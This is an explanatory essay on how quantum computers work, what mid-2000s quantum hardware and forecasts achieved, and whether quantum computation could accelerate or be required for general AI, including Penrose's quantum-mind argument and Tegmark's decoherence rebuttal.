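# Quantum computing and the pace of artificial intelligence

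## How a quantum computer works, and what it would take to speed up AI

A quantum computer uses the quantum behavior of physical systems, such as single ions in a vacuum trap or superconducting circuits near absolute zero, to store and process information. Richard Feynman and a few other physicists proposed such machines in the 1980s. Feynman did so because he thought a quantum machine was the natural tool for quantum problems. Interest widened in 1994, when Peter Shor found a quantum procedure for factoring large numbers, which would break most of the encryption that protects transactions on the internet. Since then, people have hoped that quantum computers could help with many other hard computations, including those in artificial intelligence.

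Several companies now openly aim to build general AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Building it takes enormous amounts of computation. Because of how it works, a quantum computer is much better than an ordinary one at a few tasks and worse at many others, so it would not necessarily bring general AI closer.

### Qubits and amplitudes

An ordinary ("classical") computer works on bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer works on qubits, two-state physical systems that can each be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1, called a superposition. The weights, called amplitudes, are complex numbers, but ordinary positive and negative numbers are enough to show the idea. Measuring a qubit gives 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. A qubit with amplitudes of 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1 has a 36% chance of reading 0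 and a 64% chance of reading 1. Measurement also destroys the superposition, so a qubit that reads 1 is left in state 1.

The amplitudes of a qubit in superposition describe more than our ignorance of whether it is 0 or 1. The physicist David Mermin shows this with a single gate in *From Cbits to Qbits* (2002). A gate is an elementary operation on one or a few qubits. Physically it is a laser or microwave pulse, and mathematically it is a matrix that multiplies the list of amplitudes. The Hadamard gate turns the amplitudes (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). It turns a definite 0, which is (1, 0), into (0.71, 0.71), and a definite 1, which is (0, 1), into (0.71, −0.71). In both cases, the qubit is then equally likely to read 0 or 1. But when the gate is applied to a qubit already in the equal superposition (0.71, 0.71), the result is (1, 0), and the qubit reads 0 every time. If the qubit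 had been either 0 or 1 before the gate, it would read 0 only half the time.

The outcome 1 received two contributions, one positive and one negative, which cancelled. This is called interference. Ordinary probabilities can't cancel because they are never negative, and quantum algorithms get their power from this difference.

Two qubits have four amplitudes, one for each of the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11. In general, n qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes, so describing fifty qubits takes about 10¹⁵ numbers. The US National Academies' report *Quantum Computing* (2019) adds two qualifications. First, the number of values needed to describe the qubits doubles with each added qubit only if the qubits are entangled, meaning that interactions have correlated their states. A qubit that has never interacted with the others adds just two numbers to the description. Second, measuring n qubits returns only n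 ordinary bits, however many amplitudes described them beforehand.

### A worked example with two qubits

Suppose a hidden list holds four bits, at addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11. We know that either all four bits are the same or exactly two of them are 1, and the task is to find out which. A classical computer may have to look up three bits to be certain, because the first two can match in either case. David Deutsch and Richard Jozsa found a quantum algorithm for this kind of problem, and the version in Ronald de Wolf's lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019) looks up the list only once.

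Both qubits start at 0. A Hadamard gate on each spreads the amplitude evenly over the four addresses. Then comes the single query to the list, which flips the sign of the amplitude at every address that holds a 1. A second Hadamard on each qubit mixes the four amplitudes together, and a measurement follows. If the list happens to be 0, 1, 1, 0, the amplitudes go like this:

| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
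|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hadamard on both qubits | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| One query to the list | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| Hadamard on both qubits again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The final amplitude of 00 is half the sum of the row above it, ½ × (½ − ½ − ½ + ½) = 0. The amplitudes of 01 and 10 also cancel to 0, so the machine reads 11 with certainty. If the four bits had been equal, all the signs would have matched and the machine would have read 00 with certainty. A reading of 00 therefore means that all four bits are equal, and any other reading means that two are 0 and two are 1.

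If the operator measures one step early, right after the query, the result is a random address that reveals nothing about the list. A single query has already made the amplitudes reflect all four entries, but only through their signs, which the measurement can't detect. The squares of the amplitudes, which give the probability of each address, are all ¼.

De Wolf adds a caveat that also applies to much grander claims: the quantum computer's large advantage exists only if no error is acceptable. With a list of N entries instead of four, a classical computer needs up to N/2 + 1 lookups to be certain, while a quantum computer needs one query. But a classical program that looks at a few random entries will almost always get the right answer too.

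### Why it does not try all the answers at once

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* (2021), calls the idea that a quantum computer tries every solution in parallel the "fundamental misstep" of popular writing on the subject. Measuring an equal superposition of all possible answers gives one of them at random, and anyone could pick a random answer without the machine. To do better, an algorithm's designer has to arrange the gates so that the contributions to each wrong answer cancel while those to the right answer reinforce each other. The designer has to do this without knowing the right answer, and the algorithm has to take fewer steps than a classical computer would need. Shor found a way to do this for factoring by using special mathematical structure in that problem, but most problems do not seem to have anything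 similar.

A machine that really could try every possible answer and pick out the best would make machine learning as it exists today unnecessary. Aaronson (2008), in *The Limits of Quantum Computers*, describes what such a machine could do. It could search all mathematical proofs of up to a million symbols for a correct one, go through all possible settings of a neural network to find those that best predict past stock prices, or find the shortest program that outputs the works of Shakespeare.

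These are problems whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. Computer scientists call the hardest of them NP-complete. Aaronson reports good reasons to think that quantum computers cannot solve them efficiently either, but this has not been proved. The known limits apply to "black-box" algorithms, which included every quantum algorithm known when he wrote. A full proof is out of reach for now, because nobody has proved that even classical computers cannot solve these problems quickly.

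### Quadratic and exponential speedups

How much faster a quantum computer is depends on the size of the problem. As the problem gets larger, the number of steps a quantum computer needs grows at a different rate than the number an ordinary computer needs.

With a quadratic speedup, a task that takes N steps on a classical computer takes about √N on a quantum one. Grover's search algorithm is the standard example. With an exponential speedup, the quantum running time grows with the logarithm of the problem size, while the best known classical time grows with the size itself or a power of it. If N is one trillion, its square root is one million and its base-2 logarithm is about 40.

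Both numbers are far smaller than a trillion, but the difference between them matters when quantum steps are slow. Suppose, for illustration, that one quantum step takes as long as a million classical ones. A quantum computer with the quadratic speedup would then only match a classical computer on a problem that takes a trillion classical steps, and would be slower on anything smaller. With the exponential speedup, it would still finish the trillion-step problem 25,000 times sooner.

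A speedup over the "best known" classical method may not last, because someone could find a faster one. Proving that no faster classical method exists is extremely hard, and Aaronson points out in his column that conjectured quantum speedups have repeatedly disappeared when someone found one.

### Noise, and two meanings of "qubit"

All of this assumes perfect gates and qubits that keep their state. Real qubits lose their quantum state through contact with their surroundings, a process called decoherence. Stray fields and warm objects act on a qubit like small random measurements, each of which partly collapses the superposition. Gates also introduce errors because no control pulse is exactly right.

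Classical chips have noise too, but they can remove it by, for example, treating a signal of 0.9 as a 1. A quantum gate can't do this, because an amplitude of 0.9 might be a damaged 1 or might be the correct value, so errors pass from gate to gate and accumulate. The physicist John Preskill, in *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), put the error rate of good superconducting machines at close to one in a thousand for each two-qubit gate. At exactly that rate, a run of 1,000 gates has a 37% chance of containing no error, a run of 4,000 has about a 2% chance, and a run of a billion has practically none.

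The remedy is to spread one qubit of information over several devices, so that the machine can detect and repair errors without reading the information itself. Each device, an ion, atom or circuit with its own error rate, is called a physical qubit, and the protected qubit of information they hold together is called a logical qubit. Ordinary computer memory uses 8 extra bits to protect every 64, whereas each logical qubit takes dozens or even thousands of physical qubits, according to Aaronson. A company's announced qubit count therefore means little until one knows whether it refers to physical or logical qubits.

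### What AI development consumes

Present-day AI systems are neural networks, which are essentially very large tables of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To process a piece of text, the computer turns it into lists of numbers and multiplies these by one table after another. Training repeats this process on example data and adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the error. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word), and running the finished model takes about two. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large dense matrices, which are tables whose entries are mostly non-zero and have no simple pattern to exploit.

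Besides computation, AI developers need data, research ideas, and experiments to find out which ideas work. All of this depends on chips and the electricity to run them. One input can substitute for another only up to a point. For example, a company waiting for a power connection gains little from a better source of training text.

Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, argued that a quantum computer should enter this list only as extra computation. They saw it as a black-box accelerator for problems that people have already formulated, and thought it unlikely to supply new insight into AI. That seems roughly right, though computation and ideas are harder to separate now that AI systems do part of the research. They also left open the possibility that quantum computers could help AI indirectly, by helping to find better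 materials for ordinary chips.

A quantum computer would not do the same multiplications faster. The National Academies' *Essential Hardware Components of a Quantum Computer*, a chapter of the 2019 report, put the time for one gate at tens to hundreds of nanoseconds in superconducting machines and 1 to 100 microseconds in trapped-ion machines. At those speeds, a superconducting qubit went through tens of millions of gates a second at best, while a single modern AI chip does on the order of 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of an American research workshop, quantum hardware is unlikely ever to perform elementary operations at a higher rate than classical hardware, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer of them.

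### Five conditions for a material acceleration

Five conditions must all hold for quantum computers to bring general AI significantly closer by the direct route. Versions of the same conditions apply to the indirect route through materials.

1. There has to be a reliable machine that is large enough. The useful measure is how many operations it can complete before errors spoil the result. Preskill put the machines of late 2025 at thousands of two-qubit gates, and the requirement for a wide variety of applications at billions or trillions. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) has similar brackets: a million to a billion operations for the first practical uses, and a billion to a trillion for broad ones such as chemistry and optimisation.

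2. There has to be an algorithm with a speedup for the task in hand, measured against the best classical method. Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, set the bar above quadratic: they list only problems where the classical cost grows faster than the square of the quantum cost, because they doubt that smaller gains will overcome the overheads of early machines. They also insist on comparing like with like, which is awkward for AI. Neural network training is a heuristic, a procedure that works well in practice without any general guarantee, and a quantum rival that wins on a few selected examples has not shown that it scales better.

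3. The speedup has to survive all the other costs. Someone has to load the data, correct the errors and repeat the run often enough to extract an answer, while the classical competitor is free to use thousands of chips in parallel. The size and running time at which the quantum computer finishes first, with everything counted, is the crossover point, and it may lie far beyond any problem that people want to solve. *When Does a Quantum Speedup Survive End-to-End?* (2026) proposes that anyone who claims an advantage should declare in advance how each side gets at the data and what exactly the output must be. The second item can decide the matter. One number is cheap to read out, but a trained network is billions of numbers, and a measurement yields one bit per qubit.

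4. The task has to be one that actually limits AI progress. A machine could pass every test so far on factoring and leave AI exactly where it was. Google's quantum researchers, in *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (2025), name the search for concrete problem instances with an advantage, and the matching of these to real uses, as the largest hurdles in the field. Kammerlander and colleagues go further and warn that starting from an important practical problem and looking for a quantum algorithm to fit it seldom works, since most such problems lack the necessary structure. A rough way to apply the test is to imagine that the task cost nothing at all. If it takes up 5% of the time needed to develop a new system, then even an infinite speedup saves 5%.

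5. It all has to arrive early enough. Sevilla and Moreno listed among their open questions whether reliable quantum computers would come before general AI, and did not try to settle it. The comparison involves more than two dates, because a quantum computer has to beat the classical chips and algorithms of the year in which it is switched on, which will be better than today's. And if general AI comes first, the influence may run mostly the other way, with AI systems helping to design the quantum computers.

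## Quantum hardware in the mid-2000s

In the mid-2000s, the largest quantum computers had between two and sixteen qubits, and an ordinary computer could do everything they could, but faster. Still, they were the first working machines anyone could extrapolate from. Physicists, a US government panel and a Canadian start-up used them to make forecasts, most of which can now be checked.

### Factoring 15 with seven nuclei

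In 2001, a team from IBM and Stanford University ran Shor's factoring algorithm on the number 15 (Vandersypen, Steffen and colleagues, *Experimental realization of Shor's quantum factoring algorithm using nuclear magnetic resonance*). The team used seven atomic nuclei as qubits, five of fluorine and two of carbon, in a molecule made for the purpose. Each nucleus behaves like a tiny magnet, or spin, that can point along an external magnetic field or against it, representing 0 or 1. Radio pulses rotate the spins, and interactions between neighboring spins make two-qubit gates possible. Chemists use the same technique, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), to identify molecules. The sample was a liquid at 30 °C containing an enormous number of identical molecules, each acting as a separate seven-qubit computer running the same program.

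Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding the period of a repeating sequence. To factor 15, for example, one can choose a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7, and divide the successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders repeat in the order 1, 7, 4, 13, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49, and the numbers on either side of it, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. The remainders are easy to list for a number this small, but for a number with hundreds of digits, the period is far too long to find by listing them.

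The quantum computer finds the period through interference. Three of the seven qubits held an equal superposition of the exponents 0 to 7, and the other four held the matching remainders. A set of gates called the quantum Fourier transform then made the amplitudes cancel except at multiples of 8 divided by the period. For a period of 4, these are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the team saw that pattern in the radio signal from the molecules. With 11 in place of 7, the period is 2, and they saw only 0 and 4.

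The harder of the two runs took about 300 radio pulses and up to 720 milliseconds. The nuclei kept their superpositions for 1.3 to 2.5 seconds, so the calculation used between a third and a half of the available time, and the signal was visibly distorted. The team built a model of decoherence with no adjustable parameters that reproduced most of the distortion. They considered this model, and their control over such a long pulse sequence, the important part of the work.

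As a demonstration of factoring, the experiment was much weaker. Fifteen is a convenient number because every usable base has a period of 2 or 4, which makes most of the multiplications in the general algorithm unnecessary. The team also removed gates by hand from the remaining circuit when they could work out the effect beforehand, such as a gate controlled by a qubit that was certain to be 0. *State of the art and prospects for quantum computing* (2012) gives the size of the full algorithm, without these shortcuts, as 72k³ gates for a number of k bits. Factoring 15 would then take 4,608 gates on 21 qubits, and factoring a 2,048-bit number like those used in encryption would take about 620 billion gates.

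### Why NMR could not scale

At room temperature, heat disturbs the nuclei far more strongly than the magnetic field aligns them, so they point almost at random, with a slight excess in the lower-energy direction. But an algorithm has to start from a known state, normally all zeros. NMR researchers got around this by adding up the results of a series of runs so that the random contributions cancelled. The remaining signal looked as if it came from molecules that had started in the correct state. The factoring experiment needed 36 runs.

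The trick gets exponentially harder with more qubits. n qubits have 2ⁿ possible states, and in a nearly random liquid each state holds about 1/2ⁿ of the molecules. If each nucleus has a small bias ε toward 0, the all-zeros state holds an extra share of about nε/2ⁿ, and only this extra share produces a useful signal. *Benchmarking quantum control methods on a 12-qubit system* (2006), by Negrevergne, Mahesh and colleagues, puts ε at around one in 100,000. The extra share is then about 5 in 10 million for seven qubits, 3 in 100 million for twelve, and 4 in 10¹⁹ for fifty. The factoring sample held about 10¹⁸ molecules, according to *Quantum Computing Hardware Update* (2006), a blog survey of the field. In a fifty-qubit sample of that size, the useful excess would be less than one molecule. Enlarging the sample would soon become impractical, since ten more qubits would require nearly a thousand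 times as much liquid.

The 12-qubit experiment came close to this limit. Negrevergne and colleagues, at Waterloo and MIT, used histidine, an amino acid whose molecule has 14 suitable nuclei. Two of its hydrogen nuclei were indistinguishable and had to be used as a single three-level unit, so the machine actually had eleven qubits and one "qutrit". The team passed a correlation from nucleus to nucleus until all twelve units were in a cat state, an equal superposition of "all 0" and "all 1" named after Schrödinger's cat. Then they reversed the process and measured how much signal came back. They recovered 46% of the signal expected under perfect control with three units, 16% with six, and 3% with twelve. These losses, mostly from decoherence, came on top of an exponential decline that would have occurred even with perfect control.

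Designing the pulses was also a problem, because the most accurate ones came from a computer search that requires exponentially more computation as the number of qubits grows. Using pulses that took less computation to design, the team reached only ten qubits, with 1.5% of the signal left.

It is also debatable whether these machines were quantum computers in the full sense. The liquid's state is so close to random that it contains no entanglement at any point in the calculation. Vandersypen and colleagues acknowledged this, but added that such a system still seemed hard to simulate on a classical computer as the number of qubits grows. Their own simulation of the whole seven-qubit experiment took only a few minutes. They also warned that their result did not imply that the method would scale. In his doctoral thesis, *Experimental Quantum Computation with Nuclear Spins in Liquid Solution*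 (2001), Vandersypen wrote of "well-understood scaling limitations" and hoped that other hardware would benefit from the techniques. That is roughly what happened, and by 2008 *Liquid State NMR as a Test-bed for Developing Quantum Control Methods*, by Ryan, Negrevergne and Laforest, presented liquid NMR mainly as a place to practice quantum control.

### Trapped ions and superconducting circuits

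Trapped ions avoid the problem of setting qubits to a known starting state, because a laser can do this for each ion. Electric fields hold a row of ions in a vacuum, and two energy levels of each ion serve as 0 and 1. Because the ions repel one another, they move together, and laser pulses use this shared motion to link the qubits.

In 2005, a group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put six beryllium ions into a cat state. In *Creation of a six-atom ‘Schrödinger cat’ state*, Leibfried, Knill and colleagues (2005) reported the fidelity of their states, which is 1 if a state is exactly the intended one. It was at least 0.76 for four ions, 0.60 for five and 0.509 for six. A cat-state fidelity above 0.5 shows that all the ions are entangled together. The six-ion state passed so narrowly that the group used a second test to confirm the entanglement. The gate took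 about 50 microseconds, and stray magnetic fields would have destroyed the six-ion state in about 150. Each gate also had an 18% chance of spontaneous emission, in which an ion emits light at random and spoils the state.

Häffner, Hänsel and colleagues in Innsbruck reached eight ions with a sturdier kind of entanglement, which they reported in *Scalable multi-particle entanglement of trapped ions*. They prepared a W state, a superposition of the eight states in which exactly one ion is in the lower energy level. A W state keeps much of its entanglement even if an ion is lost. The fidelity was 0.72. To establish this, the group measured the ions in 6,561 different ways, 100 times each, which took ten hours. Each additional ion triples the number of measurements, so the same check would take about 600 years for twenty ions and would be impossible for a machine of useful size.

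By 2008, ion gates had improved considerably. *Quantum computing with trapped ions* (2008) reports a 50-microsecond gate in Innsbruck that entangled two ions with a fidelity of 0.993. After 21 such gates in a row, the fidelity was still 0.8.

Superconducting qubits were several years behind. These are small electrical circuits on a chip, cooled until their resistance disappears. In one design, a current flows clockwise for 0 and anticlockwise for 1. Physicists first showed in 1999 that such a circuit could act as a qubit. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, entangled the first pair in 2006, with a fidelity of about 87%, according to *Quantum Computing Hardware Update*. Gates took nanoseconds, thousands of times less than with ions, but the circuits lost their state within microseconds. Their main attraction was that the semiconductor industry already knew how to make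 chips with many circuits on them.

The table puts the machines side by side. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Machine | Qubits | Gate time | Coherence time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMR, IBM and Stanford, 2001 | 7 | 0.22–2 ms per pulse | 1.3–2.5 s | – |
| NMR, Waterloo and MIT, 2006 | 12 | – | – | 3% of ideal signal left |
| Ions, NIST, 2005 | 6 | about 50 µs | about 150 µs for the six-ion state | 18% chance of random emission per gate; final fidelity at least 0.509 |
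| Ions, Innsbruck, 2005 | 8 | 500–1,000 µs for the whole sequence | at most about 1.16 s | final fidelity 0.72 |
| Ions, Innsbruck, 2008 | 2 | 50 µs | at most about 1.16 s | 0.7% for one entangled pair |
| Superconducting, Santa Barbara, 2006 | 2 | nanoseconds | microseconds or less | about 13% for one entangled pair |
| Superconducting, D-Wave's Orion, 2007 | 16 | does not use gates | – | – |

The error figures measure somewhat different things, so they can only be compared roughly. If each superconducting gate had a 13% error, the chance of an error-free run would fall to one half after five gates. Based on the result after 21 gates, the ions of 2008 would reach that point after about 65 gates, far fewer than the million or more that useful applications need.

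### What the US government's roadmap aimed for

The Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which funded research for the US intelligence agencies, brought together a panel of physicists and computer scientists in January 2002 to plan the next ten years. ARDA's *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* came out that December, with a second version in April 2004. According to the roadmap, a few approaches could do small numbers of operations on small numbers of qubits, but for most of the others, researchers were still working on the first qubit.

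The panel set goals for 2007 and 2012. By 2007, gates should be precise enough and error correction advanced enough for researchers to assess reliably whether the technology could scale further. By 2012, researchers should have several kinds of quantum computer for testing algorithms and designs, including a system too complex for classical computers to simulate. The panel called this "a desired outcome, not a prediction", but believed the field could get there if it kept up its momentum. In 2004, the members rejected a faster schedule because it would have meant choosing a favorite technology too early. They thought the eventual winner might not have been invented yet.

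The 2007 goal was at best half met. Ion gates were nearly 99% accurate, and the NIST group had demonstrated the steps of a simple error-correcting code on three ions. But the goal was meant to establish whether quantum computers could scale, and Carl Williams, who coordinated NIST's quantum information program, did not think anyone knew. In Route Fifty's *Quantum leap* (February 2007), he said there was no reason it couldn't be done, "but nobody sees a clear path to it."

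The field missed the 2012 goal. At the end of that year, *State of the art and prospects for quantum computing* reported that every test of Shor's algorithm so far, including a recent test with three superconducting qubits, had used a shortened version, and that the full algorithm was still far out of reach even for factoring 15. The first serious claim to have built a machine beyond classical simulation came from Google in 2019, seven years after the target date.

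### D-Wave's Orion

D-Wave, a company spun out of the University of British Columbia in 1999, planned to move much faster. On 13 February 2007, it demonstrated what it called the world's first commercially viable quantum computer to several hundred invited scientists, journalists and investors at the Computer History Museum in California. The machine, Orion, was in Burnaby, near Vancouver, and a laptop on stage sent problems to it over the internet.

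Orion's chip held sixteen superconducting niobium loops in a four-by-four grid, each about 50 micrometers across and cooled to a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. *Quantum computing – a commercial reality?* (Cartlidge, Physics World, 2007) describes how it worked. The operator set a bias for each loop toward 0 or 1 and how strongly neighboring loops were pushed to agree or disagree, rather than applying gates. These settings encoded the problem so that the lowest-energy arrangement was the best answer. The chip started in a simple state, the settings changed gradually, and at the end the sixteen currents gave a sixteen-bit answer. If the change is slow enough and nothing disturbs the system, it stays in its lowest-energy state throughout. Physicists call this adiabatic quantum computing, and special-purpose machines that work along these lines are now known as quantum annealers.

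The audience saw three demonstrations. In the first, Orion searched a database for the molecule that best matched a given one. Lawrence Ip, a Google employee who attended and reported on the event, wrote that the system checked the database one entry at a time, using the chip to score each match. Orion then worked out a seating plan for a wedding at which some guests could not sit together and others wanted to, and solved a Sudoku. According to HPCwire, a conventional computer ran the applications, turned the problems into graphs and sent only the graphs to the chip.

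By D-Wave's own account, Orion took about 100 times longer than the best classical algorithm on one of the company's PCs. But D-Wave planned to scale up quickly, to 32 qubits by the end of 2007, 512 in the first half of 2008 and 1,024 in the second half, by which time it expected to be selling machines. HPCwire listed data mining and machine vision among the applications for machines of this kind, so AI was part of the sales pitch from the beginning.

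#### The objections

Scott Aaronson (2007) collected the main criticisms in a blog post, *The Orion Quantum Computer Anti-Hype FAQ*. He first pointed out how small the machine was. Its sixteen qubits have 65,536 possible readings, and an ordinary computer can check them all in an instant. Even if Orion worked perfectly, he wrote, it would be about as useful for industrial optimisation "as a roast-beef sandwich".

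Aaronson agreed that sixteen good superconducting qubits would be a major advance, but he and the physicist Dave Bacon argued that a working demonstration of this size could not show whether the qubits were any good. A sixteen-qubit machine can solve a Sudoku without any quantum effects if a classical computer does most of the computation. To judge the machine, outsiders needed to know how accurate the qubits were and whether the design would scale, and D-Wave had published neither. Aaronson contrasted this with the factoring of 15, where the answer was no surprise but the team had explained publicly exactly how they got it.

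It was also unclear whether the method would be faster than a classical computer, even on a large, well-built machine. D-Wave's founder, Geordie Rose, claimed only that he hoped for a quadratic speedup. Umesh Vazirani, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had sat on the ARDA panel, doubted even that. An adiabatic computer has to slow down where the gap between the lowest energy and the next one is narrowest, or it will slip out of the lowest state. If it runs slowly throughout, it loses the quadratic speedup, and Vazirani thought nobody knew how to find the right moment to slow down for the problems D-Wave wanted to solve.

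Barbara Terhal, then at IBM, commented on Aaronson's blog that D-Wave's circuits probably allowed only a restricted type of interaction between qubits. She added that there was evidence that an adiabatic computer limited to this type is weaker than a general quantum computer. Rose said that Orion was not universal, meaning it could not run every quantum algorithm, but he expected to fix this with some more work.

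The publicity annoyed the critics most. Company material had promised "extremely rapid and accurate approximate answers to arbitrarily large NP-complete problems". The mathematician Greg Kuperberg replied that this could not be true, because for such problems in general a very accurate approximation is as hard to find as the exact answer. Some of the press went further than the company. The Economist wrote that a quantum computer could find the best solution "in one shot", a misconception that Aaronson had spent much of his career arguing against.

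#### The company's case

Rose's strategy was to build many qubits first and improve their quality later, while university groups were perfecting one or two qubits before adding more. Rose compared his approach to that of Celera, the private company that had raced the public Human Genome Project. Adiabatic computing suited this strategy because, according to its supporters, a system that stays in its lowest-energy state is less sensitive to decoherence. The chips could also be made with standard manufacturing processes.

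His account of the risks was more candid than the press release. In The Register's *D-Wave qubits in the era of Quantum Computing*, he admitted that the qubits might be less protected from noise than he thought, in which case "this system could dead-end after 16 qubits." He said he had strong evidence of quantum behavior but was holding it back for peer review. Asked about the missing theory, he told Cartlidge that nobody really knew how a large machine would perform, and that the only way to find out was to keep building. Frank Wilhelm, a physicist at Waterloo who was skeptical of the adiabatic approach, agreed with him about that.

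This argument seems to me better than the critics thought at the time. Theorists could say little about how noisy adiabatic machines would behave, and university groups were not going to build one with a thousand qubits. But the argument only justified an experiment, while D-Wave was advertising a product, and most people who read about the launch could not tell which it was. Investors and the Canadian government had put $38 million into the company by then.

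D-Wave's design grew past 16 qubits in November 2007, when the company showed a 28-qubit chip and used it for an image-matching task. D-Wave then fell far behind schedule. It sold a 128-qubit machine in 2011, reached about 500 qubits in 2013, and passed 1,000 in 2015, about seven years later than planned. It took years of testing to determine whether these larger machines ever beat classical computers.

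### How the forecasts turned out

Like D-Wave, the technology blogger Brian Wang forecast qubit numbers. In 2006, he expected 100 qubits between 2010 and 2014 and 1,000 between 2015 and 2020. Others estimated when quantum computers would become commercially useful, and the researchers in Route Fifty's article commonly said it would take 20 to 25 years.

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
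| ARDA's panel, 2002 and 2004 (a goal) | a system beyond classical simulation by 2012 | first serious claim in 2019 |
| Brian Wang, 2006 | 100 qubits in 2010–2014; 1,000 in 2015–2020 | annealers: 128 in 2011, over 1,000 in 2015; gate-based machines: 127 in 2021, over 1,000 in 2023 |
| D-Wave, 2007 | 1,024 qubits by late 2008 | over 1,000 in 2015 |
| Researchers in Route Fifty, 2007 | commercial use in 20 to 25 years | still open: 2027 to 2032 |

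Wang's forecast looks excellent if D-Wave's machines count, but rather optimistic if only machines that run general quantum algorithms do. For those machines, he was seven years too early on the first number and three years too early on the second. The assessment depends on which machines count because the forecast gave a number of qubits but no error rate, and D-Wave had shown that a company can add qubits fairly quickly if it is willing to accept more errors.

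Adding qubits to a gate-based machine is of little use unless the error rate per gate also falls. If each qubit in a 100-qubit machine takes part in one two-qubit gate, the machine performs 50 gates. At an error rate of 1%, about the best achieved in ion traps by 2007, the chance that all 50 work is 61%. In a 1,000-qubit machine, the same step takes 500 gates, and the chance falls to 0.7%. Restoring it to 61% would require an error rate of 0.1%, and a full calculation might need millions of such steps.

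Williams made much the same point about Orion in 2007, before he had seen it run. He said that nobody working with D-Wave's type of qubit had got past about 90% accuracy, and that the technology could not scale without control over the errors. Good superconducting machines in late 2025 had an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly a hundred times lower than that of the entangled pair of 2006. Headlines focused instead on the number of qubits, which grew by a factor of several hundred on the largest gate-based chips over the same period.

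## Does general intelligence need quantum computation?

Some people think general AI is impossible without quantum computers. One reason they give is that the human mind depends on quantum effects, so no classical machine can match it. Another is that learning and reasoning come down to optimisation problems that are too hard for classical hardware at scale. The same person often gives both reasons, though either could be true without the other.

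### Penrose's argument from mathematics

Quantum theory has long attracted people who think about consciousness, partly because individual quantum events seem to be random at a fundamental level, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness*. The best-known argument for a quantum mind is more specific. The physicist Roger Penrose made it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and it starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. If such a system is consistent and can handle ordinary arithmetic, there is a true statement of arithmetic that it cannot prove. Penrose's reasoning is roughly this:

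1. Suppose a program could establish everything that a human mathematician can. The program amounts to a formal system, F.
2. Gödel's method produces a true statement, G, that F cannot prove.
3. A mathematician who understands the method can see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that F cannot, which contradicts step 1. No program can reproduce human mathematical understanding.
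5. The brain produces this understanding, so something in the brain must behave in a way that no computer can calculate.
6. Computers can simulate the known laws of physics, at least approximately. Penrose therefore looks for the missing ingredient in something physicists do not fully understand, the collapse of a superposition. He thinks gravity causes it through a non-computable process.

The weak point is step 3. Gödel's theorem guarantees that G is true only if F is consistent, so the mathematician first has to know that F never contradicts itself. But F is supposed to contain everything a mathematician's brain can do, and nobody could check such a system for contradictions. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so F may well be inconsistent. A person can prove only "if F is consistent, then G is true", and F can prove that too. Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues (2006), in *Is the Brain a Quantum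 Computer?*, cite several published replies to Penrose and conclude that Gödel's theorem does not make mathematical insight non-computable.

Even if Penrose is right that the brain does something non-computable, an ordinary quantum computer could not do the same. A classical computer can simulate any quantum circuit of n qubits by tracking its 2ⁿ amplitudes. This may take far too long to be practical, but it means that quantum computers cannot solve any non-computable problem. The machines that Google and IonQ are building use established quantum mechanics, while Penrose's theory requires new physics.

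### Could a superposition last in the brain?

Penrose also needed a place in the brain where superpositions could survive. The anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested microtubules, hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. Microtubules consist of a protein called tubulin, which can take two shapes. In Penrose and Hameroff's joint theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), large numbers of tubulins share a superposition of both shapes and perform a quantum computation. Because the two shapes put the protein's mass in slightly different places, they bend spacetime slightly differently. Penrose thinks this makes the superposition unstable, so that it collapses by itself after about ħ/E. ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is a gravitational energy that grows with the difference between the two arrangements. According to the theory, each collapse contributes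 to a moment of consciousness. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński give a collapse time of half a second for a billion tubulins, which would be a tenth of the tubulin in about a thousand neurons.

The superposition would have to last that long in a warm, wet brain. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly the surroundings would destroy a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions move through its membrane, so in the superposition each of these ions is both inside and outside the neuron, in positions about 10 nanometers apart. Any particle that bounces off an ion carries away information about which side the ion was on, which has the same effect as measuring it. Even a single ion would stay in superposition for only about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.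 With a million ions, a collision with any one of them would destroy the neuron's superposition, so the time falls to about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

For microtubules, Tegmark used a model in which a kink (a boundary between two oppositely polarized stretches) moves along the tube. If the kink is in two places at once, the nearest ion alone destroys the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The kink takes about five million times as long to travel along a short microtubule. Tegmark's figures are rough, but his conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by several orders of magnitude. He added that a better-protected quantum system elsewhere in the brain would lose its superposition as soon as it communicated with the neurons.

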